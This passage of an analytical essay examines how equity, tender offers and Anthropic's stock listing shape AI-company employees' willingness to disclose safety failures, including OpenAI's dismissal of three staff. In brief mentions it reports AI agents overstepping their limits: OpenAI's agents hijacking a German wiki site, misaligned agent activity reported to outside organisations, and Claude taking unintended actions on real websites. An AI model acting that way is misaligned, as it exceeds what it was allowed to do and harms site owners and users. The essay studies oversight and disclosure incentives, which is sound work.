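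OpenAI's case would be easier to believe if it had told the three exactly which rules they broke. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable policy or used the policy to get rid of people who had become inconvenient. The answer could differ for each of the three.

None of the published accounts gives the amount of equity they had. Under ordinary terms, they would have lost any unvested equity and would still depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell the rest. Any such dependence did not stop them from publishing their letter about a week after the dismissals became known. It is not known whether OpenAI offered them severance for signing an agreement.

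Most of their letter was about OpenAI's future conduct. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see, and they urged it to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. So even after losing their jobs, they did not publicly reveal a new failed test or hidden incident.

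The dismissals may have made speaking up seem riskier to the remaining staff. According to the letter, communications about the case were making current employees "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why". If a colleague with $3 million of unvested equity now thinks that reporting a problem carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal instead of 5 per cent, the expected cost of reporting has risen by $150,000. That colleague does not know what the three did wrong, if anything, so cannot be sure of avoiding it.

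### *Pacing the Frontier*

More than 1,100 people from AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They were in effect asking for a way to slow their employers down, which could make their own shares less valuable.

Signing nevertheless cost each signatory very little. The employee in the earlier cost example has $4 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity. If pacing would cut the value of the shares by 20 per cent, and the letter made pacing one percentage point more likely, the letter cost this employee $14,000 in expected value. The employee's own signature accounted for only about $13 of that.

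The 20 per cent figure may be too high, or even have the wrong sign. If every company has to slow down, none loses customers to a faster rival, and all can spend less on competing. Shareholders in the company that is ahead when the limits arrive might do rather well. A leaked test result, by contrast, hurts only the company whose result it is.

Punishment was also unlikely, because a company that can dismiss three people without much disruption would struggle to dismiss several hundred for signing the same letter, especially when researchers are scarce. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal would mean an expected loss of $3,000 for the employee in the example, far more than they would lose through the signature's effect on the share price. That small risk matters more to someone without savings or a secure visa.

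The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are decent evidence that many staff wanted the industry to slow down and were willing to say so together, but very weak evidence that they would disclose a failure alone. Signatories came from several companies, one of which had about 5,300 employees by November, so most staff evidently did not sign. Turnout was lower than in the 2023 OpenAI revolt, but this doesn't prove that money influenced the decision. The OpenAI letter was a response to an emergency in one workplace, where colleagues urged each other to sign, whereas staff could ignore *Pacing the Frontier* because they were busy or disagreed with it.

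### Employees who said nothing

Reporters can interview an employee who speaks, but they usually can't find the colleague who saw the same thing and kept quiet. Large stakes can therefore look harmless even when they deter most people from speaking. Suppose 1,000 employees know about serious failures, half with small stakes and half with large ones.

| | Small stake | Large stake |
|---|---|---|
| Know about a failure | 500 | 500 |
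| Publicise it | 20 | 5 |
| Stay silent | 480 | 495 |

Employees with large stakes were only a quarter as likely to speak as the others. The public sees only the 25 people who spoke, five of whom risked fortunes. Newspapers would probably write about those five, and readers might conclude that money does not silence people. To compare the rates, a researcher would need to know how many people in each group had something to disclose.

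The people who do speak may also care unusually little about money. Coxon left two months before his first vesting date. Someone with the same opinion of Anthropic who cared more about the stock could have waited until December to resign. An incentive that doesn't affect Coxon may still influence most of his former colleagues. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's claim concerned people who might either speak or stay quiet, and such people are unlikely to become famous for resigning.

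Anonymous disclosure creates a bias in the other direction. Somebody presumably told The Information about the monitoring concerns at OpenAI, and that person might have had $50 million in shares or none. A rich employee has good reason to leak anonymously instead of resigning publicly. If many do so, a list of named whistleblowers will make large shareholders look more timid than they are.

Employees also often stay silent for innocent reasons. Someone who thinks the company handles its failures well has nothing to report, and even a severe critic may have no concealed failure to expose. Coxon, for example, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Using the share of staff who have blown the whistle to estimate how many suppress what they know would therefore give too high a number.

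Outsiders occasionally discover a failure that employees have not made public. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. Some employees must have known, and none is known to have told the public. They may have worried about their equity or their jobs, but they may also have pressed managers to disclose the incident, assumed that somebody else was dealing with it, or thought it unimportant. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents, so some employees may not have known what the company expected.

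### What a study of staff would need to measure

A useful study would begin with failures, whether or not anyone had publicised them. OpenAI notified more than 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, and those incidents would make a reasonable starting list. For each incident, researchers would identify the employees who knew about it and ask when they learned of it, how serious they thought it was and what they did. They would need to record "did nothing", "told a manager", "told a regulator", "told an outside evaluator" and "told the press" as separate answers, because each carries such different risks for the employee.

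They would then need to know each person's vested and unvested equity, other savings and signed terms. They would also have to ask how likely people thought they were to be dismissed and how easily they could find another job.

Motivated reasoning is harder to measure, because employees who wrongly judge failures to be minor appear to have had nothing to report. One solution is to ask experts who own no shares in the company to rate the same incidents from the same evidence, with the company's name removed. If employees with smaller stakes agree with the experts but those with larger stakes consistently rate the incidents as less serious, equity may be affecting their judgement.

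Early employees differ from late ones in more than wealth. They may believe more strongly in the mission or have closer friends in management. Changes in the share price partly solve this problem, because they can give similar people very different stakes. Suppose a company grants each new engineer $1 million of stock units, and its share price jumps from $20 to $30 at the end of March. Someone who joins in March gets 50,000 units, while someone who joins in April gets about 33,300. If the price later reaches $83, their grants are worth $4.15 million and about $2.77 million. Both went through the same interviews for the same job a few weeks apart, so if the two people in such pairs consistently differed in what they reported, that would be fairly good evidence that the money caused the difference.

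Getting honest answers may be the biggest obstacle. Staff at a company that has used its own AI to trace leaks have little reason to trust a questionnaire. A technique called randomised response protects people even from the survey's organisers. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth. If it lands tails, they answer honestly whether they have ever kept quiet about a serious failure. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but if 58 per cent of answers are "yes", the coin accounts for 50 points. The other 8 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 16 per cent of staff have kept quiet.

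The protection makes the results much less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 16 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If 500 of them had large stakes and 500 had small ones, the groups would have to differ by about 12 points for researchers to distinguish the gap from chance. Few AI companies have enough staff for such a survey to detect a modest effect, so it would probably have to cover several companies.

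## Whether being able to sell loosens the tie

Being able to sell shares should make it easier for employees to speak up, because an employee with cash can pay a lawyer and live for a while without a salary. How much easier depends on who controls the sale. The company controls a tender offer, so anyone who hopes to sell next year has a reason to stay in favour until then. The company has much less control over sales on a stock exchange. OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers, while Anthropic's staff have been able to sell some of their shares on Nasdaq since November 2026.

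### A tender offer from announcement to payment

The company usually negotiates the price of a tender offer with investors, often alongside a funding round. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning a staff sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same figure it was discussing with investors in a funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Staff have no part in these talks and can either accept the price or keep their shares.

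When a private company arranges a tender offer, it decides whom to invite and how much each person may sell. A listed American company making a tender offer for its own shares must open it to everyone who holds that class of share and pay them all the same price, but those rules generally do not apply to private companies. A private company can limit the offer to current staff, for example, or to people who have held their shares for two years.

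Invited holders receive the terms, and the offer normally stays open for at least 20 business days. Those who want to sell state how many shares they are offering and sign a sale agreement. If they offer more than the buyers want, the company reduces how much they can sell. Suppose the buyers have $1 billion, current staff offer $900 million of shares and former staff offer $350 million. If the company treats everyone alike, each person sells 80 per cent of what they offered. If it accepts current staff's shares first, they sell all the shares they offered and former staff sell 29 per cent of theirs. The company then records the transfers, and the buyers pay.

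| Step | How the company could favour or exclude someone |
|---|---|
| Choosing the date | Hold the sale before a group's shares qualify, or hold none |
| Sending invitations | Leave out former staff, people at competitors or one critic |
| Setting the cap | Give some people a lower limit than others |
| Drafting the sale agreement | Require sellers to give up legal claims or promise not to criticise |
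| Scaling back orders | Let current staff sell first |
| Approving transfers | Delay or refuse consent for a particular seller |

Retaliation is hard for an employee to prove at most of these steps, because each decision can have an ordinary commercial reason. The cap and the order of sale are also less noticeable than a refusal to invite someone, and can cost a former employee nearly as much.

### Exclusions that happened and powers to exclude

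OpenAI gave former employees worse terms than current ones. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two tender offers the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million. It had also excluded former employees who worked for competitors. Those who could take part may well have received the same price as current employees, as OpenAI had told Vox in May, but under these limits a former employee would have needed five tender offers to sell $10 million of equity, while a current employee would have needed one.

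Later in June, OpenAI promised that current and former staff could sell at the same time and up to the same limit, and it let people who had joined competitors take part.

The old rules applied equally to critics and to people who left quietly, but they could still discourage criticism. An employee who expected to lose their job for speaking to the press also had to expect a limit of $2 million instead of $10 million at the next sale, or no sale at all if the only employer willing to hire them was a competitor.

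OpenAI is not known to have barred anyone from a sale for criticising it, although it warned one former employee who refused to sign the 2024 exit papers that he would be ineligible. The rocket company SpaceX had a more explicit power. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that SpaceX's stock terms let it bar current and former employees from sales if it decided that they had acted dishonestly towards the company or broken its written policies. Large companies commonly have a written policy against unauthorised contact with reporters, so a company with such a power could easily use it against a whistleblower. The terms are not evidence of how often SpaceX used the power. Wilson notes that SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq in June 2026, so its staff no longer need an invitation to sell their shares once any lock-up ends.

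Someone excluded from a private company's tender offer has few other ways to sell. According to 金融界, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted in 2026 against unauthorised sales, including private transfers through special purpose vehicles. These vehicles are companies that exist only to hold shares, and investors buy a stake in the vehicle instead of the shares themselves. Companies preparing to list have good reason to want a clear record of who owns them, but blocking private sales makes former employees more dependent on the next tender offer.

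### Cash from the private sales

OpenAI's staff had sold more than $9 billion of shares by June 2026, Wilson reports, and the purchase in August added about $7 billion. More than four-fifths of the total came from the August purchase and the sale of October 2025, in which investors bought $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The former employees who spoke out in 2024 therefore had far fewer chances to turn their equity into cash than employees have had since.

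Javier Avalos, whose company Caplight tracks private share sales, told The Information that OpenAI's long-serving staff had been fully vested for a while, and that a company in this position is under "a lot of pressure to provide liquidity to employees". Staff who can leave for a rival can therefore push a company into holding share sales, while a single former employee has no such influence.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought shares from current and former staff. 金融界 reports that the company had used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, so the purchase cost nearly as much as it would use in six months at that rate. OpenAI evidently thought keeping its staff content was worth the money. But nothing obliges it to buy again, and by August it reportedly preferred to delay its listing until 2027. Staff who missed the August sale may have to wait a long time, and they cannot know whether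 there will be another before the listing.

In Anthropic's tender offer in early 2026, staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. Anthropic's valuation then rose from about $350 billion to about $1.5 trillion at the listing, so a share that an employee chose not to sell was probably worth more than three times as much by November, even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued.

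Being able to sell shares makes employees more independent only if they do sell, and a rising price is a good reason not to. Those who kept their shares in early 2026 became much richer, but they also kept more of their wealth in their employer's stock. Pau's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after the company listed, which was bad news for employees who had kept theirs.

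### Anthropic's lock-up, date by date

In the summer before its listing, Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and considering longer lock-ups than usual for the shares they kept, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that in the end the seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the offering price of $83. Other staff could sell a limited number of shares on the open market.

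Anthropic's listing prospectus was dated 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading the next day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The dates when holders may sell come from Novaknown and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| When | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders | Up to 315 million shares |
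| 15 December and 5 January | Other holders, including large investors | Up to 303 million shares each time |
| 19 January and 2 February | Other holders | Up to 353 million shares each time |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Staff and other holders | About 1.7 billion shares, including another 35 per cent of staff holdings |
| About 180 days after the listing | Founders | 29 per cent of their shares |
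| In stages over about a year | All remaining holders | The rest |

The first release was limited to a tenth of the staff group's locked-up securities and had other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price, nearly four times what OpenAI's staff received in August. An employee with the mean holding of $44 million could have sold about $4.4 million if enough had vested. For someone near the median, the figure is probably a little over $1 million before tax, which would still pay for several years without a salary.

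Nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold. MarketWatch reports that about 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, but that total does not separate employees' sales from everyone else's. Novaknown notes that directors and officers must report their trades to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while ordinary employees do not have to.

Many employees may not have been able to sell at once anyway. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported that most ordinary staff must use a trading plan with a 60-day wait. If that wait applied to the first release, only people who had set up a plan by about 20 September could sell on the first day. That was more than a month before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus and well before it disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites.

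Recent recruits also had little to sell. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If a grant vests evenly over four years, an employee has earned about 19 per cent of it after nine months. On a grant now worth $8 million, $1.5 million would have vested and the employee could still lose the other $6.5 million.

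### What Anthropic can no longer control

Once shares are free of the lock-up, Anthropic cannot decide who sells them, how many they sell or at what price. A former employee can criticise the company and sell shares through a broker the same day, as long as they have no important non-public information. Former employees gain most, because the company had little other power over their money.

The employee in the earlier cost example had $4 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity, and publicised a failure that lowered the share price by 3 per cent. The news had a 50 per cent chance of coming out anyway, so the expected loss from speaking was 1.5 per cent of the value of the shares. A former employee with the same vested equity has no unvested equity to lose. The table leaves out tax and assumes the company has no right to cancel vested shares.

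| Expected cost of publicising the failure | Private company that controls sales | Listed company, shares kept | Listed company, vested shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | $1,205,000 | $1,005,000 | $945,000 |
| Former employee | $260,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

A listing removes more than three-quarters of the former employee's expected cost, and selling removes the rest. The current employee's cost falls by only about a fifth, even if they sell every vested share, because $900,000 of it comes from the risk of losing unvested equity through dismissal, which open trading doesn't reduce. Anthropic can also still decide who receives new grants.

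The table understates what cash does for a current employee, however, because the proceeds of a sale would pay the bills after a dismissal.

Companies also keep some influence over when holders can sell. Lock-up agreements usually let the lead banks release a holder early, which lets them do favours. Current staff may also need the legal department's clearance to trade or to set up a trading plan. If the department refuses, it may be unable to explain why without revealing confidential information, so an employee who has complained about a failed test could not tell whether the refusal was legitimate or retaliatory. Former employees generally don't need clearance, though insider trading law still applies to them.

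Anthropic's staff also keep some formal say in the company after selling their shares. Anthropic created a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on the company's money. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors, so an employee who raises a failure with the board is addressing some directors chosen by people who would not lose money if the share price fell. The directors themselves may own shares. Novaknown reports that one of them, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 at the listing.

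### A price that everyone can see

Staff at a listed company can look up the share price within minutes of a disclosure, and so can their colleagues, while staff at a private company may never learn what one cost them.

A visible share price can lead colleagues to blame an employee who discloses a failure for more harm than the disclosure caused. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, a fall of 9 per cent. If an employee had publicised a failed test on the second morning, and the news had lowered the price by 3 per cent, angry colleagues could easily have blamed the employee for the whole fall. By 24 November the price was $81.91, below what investors had paid in the offering. Employees whose shares have just lost value may be less patient with a colleague who brings more bad news.

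A daily share price could also calm some fears about disclosure. If a company discloses several failures and its shares hardly move each time, staff will learn that this kind of news costs them little. Staff at a private company have no such record and may imagine much larger losses. Anthropic's staff will need to see many disclosures before they can learn anything from the price, because its ordinary movements are so large.

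The lock-up also gives employees a reason to worry about when bad news comes out. They can sell a further 35 per cent of their holdings soon after the 2026 results, and any bad news just before then would cost them money. Their managers will face the same pressure in about May 2027. Each founder still holds roughly 237 million shares, Novaknown reports, so the 29 per cent that they may sell then was worth about $5.6 billion at the price on 24 November. A manager who receives a worrying test result that April has an obvious reason to want another month of study before disclosing it. Founders who serve as directors or officers must at least report their sales, so outsiders could see if they sold shortly before Anthropic disclosed a failure.

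### Selling before the news comes out

A long-term owner has less reason to want a failure disclosed early if they can sell shares before it surfaces. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the employee 3 per cent of the holding's value, while silence cost an expected 4.8 per cent. Silence would cost less than disclosure if the employee could expect to sell more than 37.5 per cent of the shares before the failure surfaced.

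Anthropic's lock-up moves staff towards that point. Suppose an employee whose shares have all vested sells a tenth of them in the first release, then discovers a flaw in December. A trading plan already in place will sell another 35 per cent of the original holding after the results, which is 39 per cent of the employee's remaining shares. If the flaw stays hidden until that sale, the expected cost of silence is 2.9 per cent of the value of those remaining shares, slightly less than the 3 per cent for disclosure. Before the first release, with no sale in prospect, the same employee would have lost less by disclosing it.

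The margin is so small that slightly different numbers would reverse it. On these figures, an employee with less vested equity could sell much less and, if dismissal were not a risk, would still prefer early disclosure. Insider trading law also bars anyone from setting up a new sales plan after discovering an important undisclosed flaw, so the temptation mostly affects people who had already scheduled their sales. They can benefit without doing anything dishonest, by saying nothing until the plan has run.

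Being able to sell has opposite effects on two employees who know about the same failure. One has already sold enough to live on but still owns shares that will stay locked up for months, and so has both the financial security and a reason to speak. The other is due to sell most of a large holding in three weeks, and so has a reason to stay quiet until then. A staged lock-up puts some staff in each position at different times, while a tender offer puts nearly all of them in the second position just before every sale.

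### Departures and criticism since the listing

The listing is less than three weeks old, and most staff shares are still under the lock-up, so any change in behaviour has had little time to appear. On the morning trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. There is no public count of departures since then.

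One departure did attract attention. On 25 November, 新浪网's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, relayed a rumour that an engineer who worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was joining OpenAI. He had already announced that he was leaving, but not where he was going. Moving to a competitor is an ordinary career decision, and the report contains no complaint about safety.

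Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. Nolan did not name the former employees or report whether they still owned shares, so readers cannot tell whether the listing made them more willing to talk. They described a general change in the company, as Jacob Coxon had in September, when the shares were still private.

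The harshest criticism in Nolan's article came from Steven Adler, who said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler used to work at OpenAI, so the end of Anthropic's control over share sales is unlikely to explain why he spoke so openly.

No current or former employee is known to have publicised a specific, previously hidden failure at Anthropic since the shares began trading. There may have been none to publicise, and an employee who reported one to a regulator would probably not have told the press. The release after the 2026 results, probably early in 2027, will be a better test because staff can sell more than three times as much as in the first release. If a lack of cash has been the main obstacle to speaking out, more former employees should come forward in the following months. The change should be much smaller among current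 staff with large unvested grants.
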